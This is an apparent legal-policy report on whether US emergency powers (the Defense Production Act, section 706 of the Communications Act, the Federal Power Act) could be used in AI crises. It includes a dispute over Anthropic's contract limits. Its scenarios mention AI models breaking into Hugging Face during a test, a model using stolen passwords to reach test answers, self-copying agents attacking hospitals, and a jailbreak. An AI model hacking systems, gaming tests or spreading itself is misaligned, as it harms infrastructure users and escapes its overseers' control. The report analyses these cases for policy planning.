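Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. The current definition of national defence, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act, still starts with military and energy production but also covers "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". A second sentence adds emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Congress added stockpiling in 1953, space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

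The part of the Act's definition of national defence that matters most for AI is the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The Act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that damage to them would have a debilitating effect on national security, including the economy and public health. It doesn't require an attack or physical destruction. When hospitals, water supplies and payments fail across several states in case C, protecting and restoring them counts as national defence, whoever is running the agents. Repairing one clinic's booking system probably would not count, because the country can manage without it.

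The Act's four examples of homeland security all concern terrorism, so the term is narrower than it sounds. Officials who do not know who is behind an incident would therefore do better to invoke critical infrastructure protection. Emergency preparedness is a useful second argument because the Stafford Act defines "hazard" broadly.

The Act also leaves most of the judgement to the president, who may use Title I, the part about commands, for whatever the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The president does not have to declare an emergency first. Presidents have used the Act for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and one Senate bill would add housing to the definition of national defence. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense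 Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". A company resisting an order in an AI crisis would therefore have little hope of showing that the order's purpose was not national defence. It would do better to argue that the Act does not allow that kind of order.

### How an order reaches a company

Title I gives its powers to the president, who has delegated most of them. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, divides them by type of resource. The secretary of agriculture is responsible for food, the secretary of energy for energy, the secretary of health and human services for health resources, the secretary of transportation for civil transport, and the secretary of defense for water. The secretary of commerce is responsible for everything else, including computing capacity and access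 to AI models.

Before Commerce can give orders, another official must find in writing that the programme promotes the national defence. The secretary of defense makes this finding for military programmes, the secretary of energy for energy programmes, and the secretary of homeland security for nearly everything else, including the rescue of hospital networks in case C. A president can change these arrangements quickly. In March 2020, five days after declaring a national emergency, President Trump issued an order giving the health secretary the power over medical supplies for COVID-19.

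The usual tool is a rated order, which is an ordinary purchase contract with a priority rating and a delivery date. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may require "any person he finds to be capable" of the work to accept such an order and perform it before other work. *Priorities and Allocations*, part of the government's purchasing rules, sets out two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated work, and a DX order goes ahead of DO orders too. The company passes the rating on to its suppliers so that a shortage of parts does not delay the job.

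Title I's other power, allocation, lets the government decide how "materials, services, and facilities" are shared out, "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. The government need not buy anything to use it. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship. Trump made that finding for protective equipment and ventilators in a 2020 order.

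A company that obeys an order may have to break promises to its other customers, but the Act protects it. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, nobody owes damages or penalties for the results of complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A company that wilfully disobeys Title I commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An AI developer could easily pay the fine, but the prison term would matter to its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

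### Computing power for the defenders in case C

Suppose that on the second day of case C, CISA wants to use several thousand AI chips for a week to search hospital networks for traces of the agents, but the cloud companies are fully booked. The secretary of homeland security finds in writing that restoring the hospitals' systems promotes the national defence. CISA then places a DO-rated order with a cloud company for use of the chips starting that evening.

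The company must accept the order if it sells that kind of capacity and the government will pay its normal price. It moves the order to the front of its queue, which delays a film studio's rendering job by a week. If the studio sues over the delay, the company can cite the liability protection. Title I doesn't limit how long such an order may last, so the contract sets the end date. CISA still has to find the money, some of which could come from the cyber fund if the secretary had also declared a significant incident.

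A rated order can also give CISA's analysts priority access to a frontier model that the developer already sells. But they would get the same model as everyone else, with safeguards like those that blocked Hugging Face's analysts in July. Officials can order a version that refuses less if the developer already offers one to security firms. Otherwise, they would be asking for something the developer doesn't sell, and the law on that is uncertain.

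### The threat to Anthropic

That uncertainty came up in a dispute unrelated to any emergency. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and threatened to use the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had originally agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

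The law professor Alan Rozenshtein analysed the threat the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He thought the answer depended on whether the government demanded the same Claude without the contract's limits or demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards from the model itself.

Both demands raise the question of whether the government can use the Act to make a company supply something it does not ordinarily supply. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have said that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, disagrees, arguing that Congress should have said so clearly if it had meant that. The Commerce Department's regulation partly supports Baker, because it lets a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. But that protection applies, in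 Rozenshtein's words, "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", so the government could remove it during a dispute.

The statute's wording can support either side. Its reference to any person "capable" of the work favours the government, because a company can be capable of making something it has never sold. But the president may compel acceptance of an order only "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and priority makes most sense when other orders are already waiting. Baker's reading is more natural, although a court might hesitate to adopt it in an emergency.

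To defend its demand that Anthropic drop the contract limits, the government would say that Claude has the same weights and abilities whatever the contract says, and that it only wants different terms of sale. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version of Claude without them. The regulation also helps Anthropic a little here, because it lets a company reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, again unless Commerce directs otherwise. The government has a better argument under the allocation power, which includes the words "upon such conditions". Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably tilts the question towards the government, while Charlie Bullock, who has written on the DPA and AI, said neither side has a "slam dunk".

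The DPA's broad wording is a less reliable basis for action because it has rarely been used. Baker found that officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Judges have also become suspicious of agencies that claim vast authority from old, general wording. Under the major questions doctrine, they expect Congress to grant such authority clearly, and Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government can answer that Congress did speak clearly about directing industry, since that is the purpose of the DPA. That argument is strong when the government demands priority for its orders, but weakens the less a demand resembles that.

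Retraining is much harder to justify under the Act, because a retrained Claude looks like a new product. The government can point to the Act's definition of services, which includes work needed for the "development" of a critical technology item, and the president decides which technologies are critical. But this shows only that retraining can be a service. The Act would still have to let the government demand a service that the company does not offer.

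Rozenshtein compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in court procedure. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which explicitly allows compulsion. Anthropic would also have a free speech argument if courts treat decisions about training a model as a kind of editorial choice, a question the Supreme Court has not settled.

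An order to add safeguards would raise the same problem. If officials in case A told the developer to retrain its model so that the jailbreak no longer worked, they too would be ordering a product that did not yet exist. More people would sympathise with their purpose than with Hegseth's, but the Act doesn't distinguish between the two purposes.

No court ruled on any of this. The Pentagon instead used a different power to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which seems inconsistent with the idea that its model was indispensable to the country. If the government had issued an order, the company would probably have complied under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and asked a judge within days to suspend it. Officials may not need to issue an order. Baker observes that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage", and a developer in a real crisis would have stronger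 reasons to give way than Anthropic had in February.

### Could the Act forbid a sale?

In case A, officials want the developer to stop selling. A rated order does not help, because it is a contract to supply something and officials don't want anything supplied. They might try to buy all the computing capacity on which the model runs, so that no other customer could use it. That would be very expensive, and a judge would quickly see that the government had no use for the capacity.

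The allocation power offers a better argument. Allocating something means deciding who gets it and who does not. When officials rationed copper during the Korean War, some civilian factories had to go without. The Commerce Department's current regulation, the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, requires companies to accept allocation orders. One type, the directive, can require a company to stop producing an item or to stop using particular services or facilities. On this reading, Commerce could direct the developer to make the model available only to vetted defenders. The purpose would be to protect critical infrastructure, which the definition plainly covers.

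This argument is respectable, and government lawyers would probably make it if they had no other. Its main weakness is that rationing is a response to shortage. A ban on public sales would control the general distribution of the model in the civilian market, so the president would have to find that the model was scarce and essential to national defence. In case A it is neither, and officials want to restrict it because too many people can already use it. They might reply that the finding is required only for a "material", and that access to a model is a service. But Trump's 2020 order treated "applicable services" as part of the materials it controlled, which would make that reply harder to defend.

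The history supports the same reading. In 1953 Congress kept these powers for defence production and generally ended them for the civilian market, except where shortages would cause real hardship. The Commerce regulation follows that policy by reserving allocation for times when supplies fall short or priority orders would badly disrupt the economy. Commerce could change its regulation through the normal rulemaking procedure, which the Act requires, but it could not change the statute.

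Allocation fits case C better, at least in the version where the agents run on a cloud company's servers and defenders urgently need computing power, because computing power is then scarce. Commerce could allocate those servers to the defenders, which would take them away from the agents. This would work only if officials knew which servers to name and had the order in place before the agents moved. If other computing power were plentiful, the shortage would be a pretext. The Act would be no use against the downloaded copies in case D, since no single company controls them.

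### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, and it has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years: from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in the autumn of 2025.

| Law | When it took effect | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 | August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
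| *Lapse of about six weeks* | October 2025 | |
| Stopgap funding act | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding act | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but will expire on the 11th unless Congress extends it again. The latest extension is a single sentence in the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, which passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. After the extension, on 8 October, the government announced up to $150 million in Defense Production Act funding for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

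A lapse would remove the power to place new rated orders and to allocate computing capacity, but four sections of the Act would remain in force. One would continue to protect companies from lawsuits for having obeyed an order before the lapse. Another lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust law. AI developers could use it to plan a joint response to an incident, but could not force a competitor to take part. The other two limit wage and price controls and allow the president to block certain foreign investments. Existing contracts would also remain valid, according to PolicyRisk's *Termination of Chapter*, an unofficial summary of the law, but it is less clear whether suppliers would still have to prioritise them.

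A separate 1975 law keeps the president's power to prioritize work that would "maximize domestic energy supplies" in force even if the Act expires. During a lapse, officials in case F could therefore still move orders for replacement grid equipment, but not for computers to help hospitals, to the front of a factory's queue. They would have to find that the equipment was scarce and essential and that there was no other reasonable way to get it.

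Congress is considering a longer renewal in H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the expiring parts to 30 September 2031 and add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but it had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, but only to study how such technology affects national defence.

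Its biggest change for an AI crisis would be to let the president use Title I's priority power only to deal with a declared national emergency, a public health emergency, or a "natural disaster" declared under the Stafford Act. (The Stafford Act has no declaration of that name, so the term's meaning could be disputed.) Case C is not a natural disaster, and the health secretary might not call it a public health emergency, so the president would have to declare a national emergency first. That takes a signature and would delay the defenders little. The new condition would matter more in a dispute like the one with Anthropic, where the Pentagon wanted better contract terms and had no emergency to cite. Even then, an administration might try to rely on one of the many national emergencies already in force.

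## Emergency control of communications networks

A president who has no power to order a model switched off might try to cut its connections instead. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over communications equipment. This power covers radio in almost any national emergency, but cables only during a war or threat of war. Frontier models run in data centres that send nearly all their traffic by cable, so the radio power would do little in most AI incidents.

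### What section 706 allows

The text, which is section 606 in title 47 of the U.S. Code, contains four powers with different triggers.

| Subsection | Trigger | What the president may do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A war in which the United States is engaged | Make carriers, such as telephone companies, give priority to messages essential to national defence |
| (b) | The same | Use the armed forces to stop people obstructing communications |
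| (c) | A proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve US neutrality | Change the rules for radio equipment, close it, or put it under a department's control |
| (d) | A proclamation of war or threat of war involving the United States | Do the same to equipment for wire communication |

The first two would rarely matter in an AI crisis. Officials can already get priority for their calls in peacetime through standing programmes, such as the Wireless Priority Service for mobile phones. Subsection (b) concerns people who obstruct communications by physical force or threats of it, so it would not cover an AI agent that floods a network with traffic.

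Under subsections (c) and (d), the president can have equipment closed and removed, or let a government department use or control it. Control could be more useful than closure, because engineers could block the AI agents' traffic while the network kept carrying a hospital's. The government must compensate the owner for use or control, but the section does not require it to do so for closure. An owner who thinks the president's figure is too low receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for the rest of what they believe they are owed.

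The wire power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. Congress can end it sooner by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, though a 1983 Supreme Court decision against similar provisions makes that check legally doubtful. The radio power has no end date of its own. A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the section faces a fine of up to $5,000. An individual can go to prison for up to a year, or up to twenty years if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

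### Why cables have a stricter trigger

The difference predates the internet. A 1912 radio law let the president close stations in time of "war, public peril or disaster", according to notes in the U.S. Code. Presidents had no such standing power over telegraph and telephone lines. The president had received control of both wire and radio systems in the First World War, but that authority had lapsed, according to the congressional committee that reported the later wire bill. Congress restored the wire power in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, but only for war or the threat of war.

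The original definition of wire communication in the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* covers signals sent "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection", which easily includes optical fibre. A question typed into a phone travels by radio to a mast or Wi-Fi router, then by cable to the data centre where the model runs. In an ordinary national emergency, the president could therefore shut down the mast but not the cable. Agents in one data centre attacking machines in another might never use a radio link.

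David Frum, a writer who worked in George W. Bush's administration, has warned that President Trump's emergency powers over communications are so broad that "he could take over the internet" (Raw Story, *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'*, 1 December 2026). The president could take over cables only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. But section 706 does not define a threat of war or require Congress to agree that there is one, so a president willing to make the proclamation would face few obstacles at first.

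### Who holds the power, and who has used it

Only the president can make the proclamation. Under Executive Order 13618, which President Obama signed in July 2012, two White House advisers could only recommend how to use section 706 (Federal Register, *Assignment of National Security and Emergency Preparedness Communications Functions*, 2012). President Trump changed this in December 2020 with *Governance and Integration of Federal Mission Resilience* (Executive Office of the President, 2020). The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a White House advisory office, now holds the powers in (a), (c) and (d) once the president has made the necessary proclamation. The president keeps the power to send troops.

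The 2012 order also made the Department of Homeland Security the federal lead for restoring communications, so one official would decide what to close while another department worked to get networks running again. The order directs the department to meet priority needs by using commercial and privately owned resources "when appropriate". EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has described the order as letting the department seize private facilities, but the wording is weaker than that, and an executive order cannot create a power of seizure that Congress has not granted.

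The section has very little history of use. Notes in the U.S. Code list an executive order of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations and on priority for communications. President Truman revoked it in 1947. Bullock and colleagues' statement that presidents have never used subsection (c) therefore seems too strong. Later orders in the same notes transfer the authority from one agency to another, and none of them concerns a computer network.

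### Is a data centre a "facility or station"?

Subsection (d) covers "any facility or station for wire communication". The government's best argument that this includes a data centre is based on the Act's definition of wire communication, which includes all the "facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to a transmission, including the receipt and delivery of messages. A data centre receives requests and delivers answers by cable.

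A cloud company would reply that equipment is "incidental" to a transmission only if it serves the transmission, and that in a data centre the cables serve the computing. The government's reading would also make a bank with a telephone switchboard a facility for wire communication. The company has the stronger argument, but winning might not help it much, because the fibre links and routers at the edge of the site plainly are for wire communication. Closing them would cut the model off from its customers. The model could keep running inside, and every other business using the site would also lose its connection.

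Section 706 applies less clearly to an AI model than to a building. A model consists of numbers and software, which are neither a facility nor a station, so the president could control it only through the equipment it depends on. The same is true of a cloud service spread over many sites. The section grants no express power over data centres like the one some people have proposed in the UK.

Besides radio stations, the radio subsection covers any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation within a very wide range of frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Bullock and colleagues think most of the computers and servers used for AI arguably fit this description, since they emit radiation in that range and can help people navigate. Servers that send and receive data through optical fibre might not be covered.

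The subsection's history counts against that reading. Congress amended it in 1951 to deal with radio facilities that an enemy might use for navigation, and the faint radio noise from a rack of servers is no use for that. Bullock and colleagues themselves rated such a use of the Act unlikely, because it would be "completely unprecedented" and they were unsure whether courts would accept it. Closing one data centre in a crisis would be a much smaller step than the licensing programme they had in mind, but a court would still have to decide whether a server is this kind of device.

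### Cases B and C

Section 706 would not help in case B. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, closing radio stations would not have stopped them, and nobody could plausibly have called a company's failed test a threat of war. OpenAI could also disconnect its own computers as soon as it knew what the models were doing.

In case C, the president could easily proclaim a state of public peril or disaster because hospitals and water supplies would be failing. The proclamation would not have to name a culprit or a foreign source. It would allow the president to use the radio power, which might slow the agents where they reached equipment over mobile networks. The power would not affect the servers running the agents, because those are connected by fibre.

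To close the fibre links, the president would have to proclaim a threat of war. That would be defensible if intelligence pointed to a foreign government, but it would strain the meaning of "war" if nobody was directing the AI agents, because a war needs an enemy. In the first days, when officials could not tell which was the case, a president would probably argue that a foreign attack was a real possibility and therefore a threat. Once investigators ruled that out, the legal basis for the closure would begin to weaken.

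Officials would also have to know which links to close. Participants in RAND's exercise thought the country had not worked out how to find compromised systems, and AI agents that can copy themselves may move before an order takes effect.

### Cutting off the people who repair the damage

Closing a network also disconnects the people trying to fix the problem. In case C, a hospital's engineers may need the internet to restore patient records from a cloud backup. CISA's analysts may be searching the hospital's systems from another city. If the agents run on a commercial model, its developer may be trying to send an update that stops them. Meanwhile, an agent already inside the hospital's network can keep deleting files without any outside connection.

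Federal emergency planning assumes that networks will keep working. Executive Order 13618 states that the government must be able to communicate "at all times and under all circumstances", and the Congressional Research Service's *National Security and Emergency Preparedness Communications* includes the internet among the systems officials use for this. The programmes that give officials' calls priority on congested networks would not work if those networks were shut down.

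The harm from a shutdown depends on how much of the network is cut off. Disconnecting one data centre hurts its customers but leaves most defenders able to work, while closing a region's networks could easily do more harm than the agents. Defenders can also prepare by keeping open-weight models on their own machines, where they still work if the connection goes down. Hugging Face used a model this way to analyse the July intrusion.

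### The "kill switch" bills of 2010 and 2011

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have given the president a narrower power to order emergency measures during a major cyberattack. Critics called this power an internet "kill switch". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that the bill included authority to "shut down or limit Internet traffic on private systems", according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010).

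The sponsors replied that the president already had a broader power. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), Lieberman and Collins described section 706 as "nearly unchecked authority" and noted that the Department of Homeland Security had just named it as one of the powers a president would rely on in a cyberattack. They quoted the subsection on wire communications, which requires war or a threat of war. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, went further. Dark Reading's *There's No (New) Internet Kill Switch* quoted him as saying that subsection (c) already let the president shut down internet traffic in a national security emergency. That is doubtful for most of the internet, because subsection (c) covers radio.

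The bill had limits that section 706 lacks. Emergency measures would have lasted 30 days at a time, and no more than 120 days in total without Congress's approval. They had to be the "least disruptive means feasible", which partly answers the objection about repairs. They also applied only to listed systems whose failure would cause a catastrophe, which the department judged by a combination of factors such as more than 2,500 prompt deaths and over $25 billion in first-year economic damage. In case C, the president could probably have ordered the operator of a listed power or water system to disconnect it, but an ordinary data centre running the agents would probably not have been on the list.

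The committee approved the bill unanimously, but it went no further that year. In January 2011 Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, shut down internet communications during protests, which made the idea look worse. The senators reintroduced their bill in February as the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act of 2011* (2011), adding a clause that barred federal officials from acting to "shut down the Internet", even if section 706 allowed it. When introducing the bill, Collins called the 1934 law "a crude sledgehammer built for another time and technology", according to the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2011).

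The new clause banned closing "the Internet", but it might not have stopped a president from closing one data centre or the networks of one city. According to the bill's findings, a shutdown of the internet was technically impossible because the country had thousands of internet providers. The ACLU agreed that nobody could turn off the whole internet, but pointed out that the government could still shut down websites and servers.

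Civil liberties groups remained opposed, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011). The bill had a hearing in May 2011 and then died, as LegiScan's *US SB413* (2011) records. Its failure left the broader power in place: a copy of the U.S. Code's *War powers of President* checked in April 2026 lists no amendment to section 706 since Congress renumbered it in 1984. (The AI Kill Switch Act, a recent bill, borrows the phrase but is about AI systems.)

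### The procedure for shutting down mobile networks

The U.S. government has had a procedure for shutting down mobile phone service, called Standard Operating Procedure 303, since March 2006. Judge James Boasberg explained in *Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013) that its purposes include stopping people from setting off bombs by remote control. EPIC's complaint, reprinted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Appendix* (2014), describes the steps. A state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre requests a shutdown. A national coordinating centre asks the requester a series of questions, then notifies the phone companies in the affected area. The same steps are used to restore service.

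Interest in shutdowns grew in August 2011, when officials of the San Francisco area's BART rail system cut mobile service in four stations for three hours to prevent a protest. EPIC asked for the full text of the procedure in July 2012. The department first replied that it could not find the document. EPIC sued, and in November 2013 Judge Boasberg ordered the department to release it. An appeals court reversed the decision in February 2015, holding that the department could withhold much of the text, and perhaps all of it, because publication could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or safety. The department released a little more of the text that July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

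The courts ruled only on secrecy, so they have not decided whether a shutdown under the procedure would be lawful. The legal research site midpage (2015) describes the process as voluntary. If so, a phone company could refuse, and officials would then have to rely on subsection (c), which covers mobile masts but requires a presidential proclamation.

The procedure's checks on who is making a request would matter in any AI shutdown plan, although the procedure would not stop agents that communicate by cable. The department argued in court that publishing the text would help people impersonate officials and get past those checks. AI that can imitate a voice makes impersonation easier, and in case C a forged request could lead a phone company to cut off the hospitals' staff.

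## Emergency orders to the electricity grid

A data centre can keep running a model without network links, but not without electricity. Two emergency powers in the Federal Power Act, the main US law on the electricity industry, let the secretary of energy give orders about the grid. Section 215A covers attacks and solar storms, and section 202(c) covers power shortages. Together they cover most of the ways AI could cause a blackout. Neither lets officials switch off a data centre merely because a model inside it is dangerous, though section 215A might if the model were attacking the grid.

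### The two powers compared

| | Section 215A | Section 202(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "grid security emergency" | War, or an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, "or other causes" |
| Who makes the declaration | The president, in writing | The secretary of energy |
| What the secretary may order | Any emergency measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability | Temporary connections, and the generation, delivery, exchange or transmission of electricity |
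| Whom the orders bind | Grid reliability bodies, and the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure | Owners and operators of equipment that generates, transmits or distributes electricity |
| Time limit | 15 days, renewable | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law; otherwise whatever the order specifies |

Congress added section 215A, codified at *§ 824o–1* of the U.S. Code, in December 2015. A grid security emergency can arise from a malicious act that uses electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that disables electronics). It can also arise from a geomagnetic storm, when solar activity disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Either event must disrupt devices or networks essential to the grid and significantly harm its reliability. A direct physical attack that does such harm also counts. Imminent danger of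 any of these events is enough, so the president does not have to wait for a blackout.

The section protects power stations, high-voltage lines and their control systems if losing them would harm security, the economy or public health. Once the president has signed the directive, the secretary can issue orders without notice or a hearing. The secretary needs a new directive from the president to renew an order after 15 days.

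Section 202(c) dates from 1935 and does not involve the president. A 2015 amendment added its 90-day limit (*§ 824a* of the U.S. Code) and excused power companies from environmental law when an emergency order forces them to break it. The secretary can renew such an order as often as the emergency requires.

### How the shortage power became routine

Until May 2025, officials reserved section 202(c) for brief crises such as storms. By the following March, the Department of Energy (DOE) had issued more than 40 orders and extensions, more than in any comparable period in two decades, according to POWER Magazine's *DOE has issued more than 40 Section 202(c) emergency orders*. Some of the first orders directed Puerto Rico's power authority to run more generators and clear vegetation near its lines (DOE, 2025). A later order required the owners of a broken coal unit in Colorado to repair it (RTO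 Insider, *Federal Power Act Section 202 (c)*, 2026).

Orders then became more frequent. DOE (2026) lists 53 numbered orders between 24 January and 30 November 2026, not counting extensions issued under an earlier order's number. Many of the 53 renewed earlier orders, including four in a row for one Michigan coal plant. Twenty-three told companies to keep particular power stations available, many of which had been due to close. Another 17 had operators run generators harder to meet demand, often beyond what their pollution permits allowed. The remaining 13 let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites.

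Michigan and several other parties challenged a DOE order that kept the J.H. Campbell coal plant open past its planned closure in 2025. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled in September that DOE had exceeded its authority. The court limited section 202(c) to cases where an electricity shortage threatens serious harm and DOE, rather than the states, must act immediately. DOE still issued a seventh order for the plant in November. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order* (Walton, 2026) reports that the plant's owner had by then spent more than $300 million keeping it open. The court has since rejected DOE's attempt to overturn the ruling, according to *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland, 2026).

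The ruling matters for AI because "or other causes" had looked like the most flexible phrase in the statute. The secretary can still act on an electricity shortage whatever its cause, including an AI model. But the power now appears not to cover an AI incident without an electricity shortage.

### Case F with an attacker, and without one

If people use AI to attack the grid's control systems, section 215A plainly applies, because the attack is a malicious act using electronic communication. The president doesn't have to name the attacker or show that the attack came from abroad. The secretary could order utilities to disconnect their control systems from outside networks and run equipment by hand. If the attack had already shut down power stations, section 202(c) would also let the secretary order other stations to make up the lost power, and the DPA could speed up the supply of replacement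 parts.

It is harder to say whether an act can be malicious if nobody intended harm. Suppose that a model under test, like those in case B, uses stolen passwords to break into a utility's network in search of the answers to its test, and disables a control system in the process. The developer had no malice, and it is debatable whether a model can have any. The government would argue that breaking in with stolen passwords is malicious whatever the purpose. That reading is reasonable, and a judge would probably be reluctant to reject it during a blackout, but the section does not define "malicious".

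The argument fails if there is no intruder. For example, a utility's own AI agent for scheduling power stations might shut down too many of them because of a faulty forecast. Section 215A doesn't apply to such a mistake, even if the blackout is as bad as one from an attack. Section 202(c) does apply, because there is a shortage of electricity, so the secretary could order other plants to run and neighbouring grids to send power. The statute does not mention the software that utilities use, so an order to turn off the agent would be hard to justify, but the utility would have good reason to do that itself.

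### When data centres drop off the grid

In the other version of case F, several large data centres stop drawing power at once, leaving the grid with too much power. This has already happened at least three times in the Virginia area served by the utility Dominion.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the first, on 10 July 2024. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid under federal supervision. At about 7 p.m. a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The line's automatic controls tried three times at each end to switch it back on, resulting in six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted at most 66 milliseconds and reduced the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

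Data centres have batteries that take over when the voltage dips. Many data centres return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some count the dips, and after a set number, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay on it until staff reconnect them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, and all of it came from data centres disconnected by their own equipment.

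With that demand gone, power stations were producing more than customers were using. The grid's frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was raising it. Neither change was dangerous. NERC was concerned because operators had long planned for losing a big power station but not for losing so many customers at once, and because data centres were growing fast.

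The event of 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, another line failure first caused data centres to cut their demand by 2,970 megawatts. That raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Demand across PJM's whole region fell by nearly 4 per cent. Operators brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, and NERC's standards allow 30. The second drop in demand is more worrying because the first one caused it.

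Neither emergency power fits these events well. A broken part is not a malicious act, so section 215A does not apply. Even if an AI agent had hacked the data centres' power controls, officials would still have to show that it had disrupted devices essential to the grid, and a data centre's own batteries may not qualify. Section 202(c) now requires inadequate supply, but these events produce a surplus. DOE could use that power if the surge then shut down power stations and left too little electricity.

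Timing is a bigger obstacle than wording. Operators had dealt with the 2026 event before anyone in Washington could have drafted an order. An order could help more in the hours after such an event, since NERC warns that data centres could cause new problems if they all reconnect in an uncontrolled way.

Rules made in advance would do more good. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres and similar users, with the first set due by 31 December. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. But PJM had said in August that the first set would not require data centres to stay connected through brief dips in voltage, and that it expected that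 requirement in 2027.

### Orders to use backup generators

In January 2026 DOE applied section 202(c) directly to data centres. As Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to prepare to use their customers' backup generators. DOE estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of this backup capacity was unused, according to Click2Houston's *U.S. Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026).

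DOE's *Order No. 202-26-01*, issued on 24 January, let ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, direct data centres and other large sites to run their backup generators. ERCOT could do this only as a last resort, when it was cutting power to customers or about to start. The order exempted generators serving critical needs, such as those at hospitals, emergency call centres and water plants, and it expired after three days. An amended order the next day also required the sites to run their generators when ERCOT told them to, according to ERCOT (2026). Similar orders for PJM and the utility Duke Energy followed on 26 January.

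These orders changed where a data centre got its power but left its computers running, so any AI model running there would have continued to work normally. A data centre that runs on its own generators takes less power from the grid, which leaves more for homes.

Despite the number of orders, it is uncertain whether section 202(c) covers data centres. DOE's regulation, in the eCFR, applies the section to any "entity" that owns or operates generating equipment, which could describe a data centre with diesel generators. But the regulation calls a corporation of this kind a "utility", and a cloud company is not a utility in the ordinary sense. The statute doesn't say who must obey an order. The Michigan case concerned a power station, so it doesn't settle whether a data centre must.

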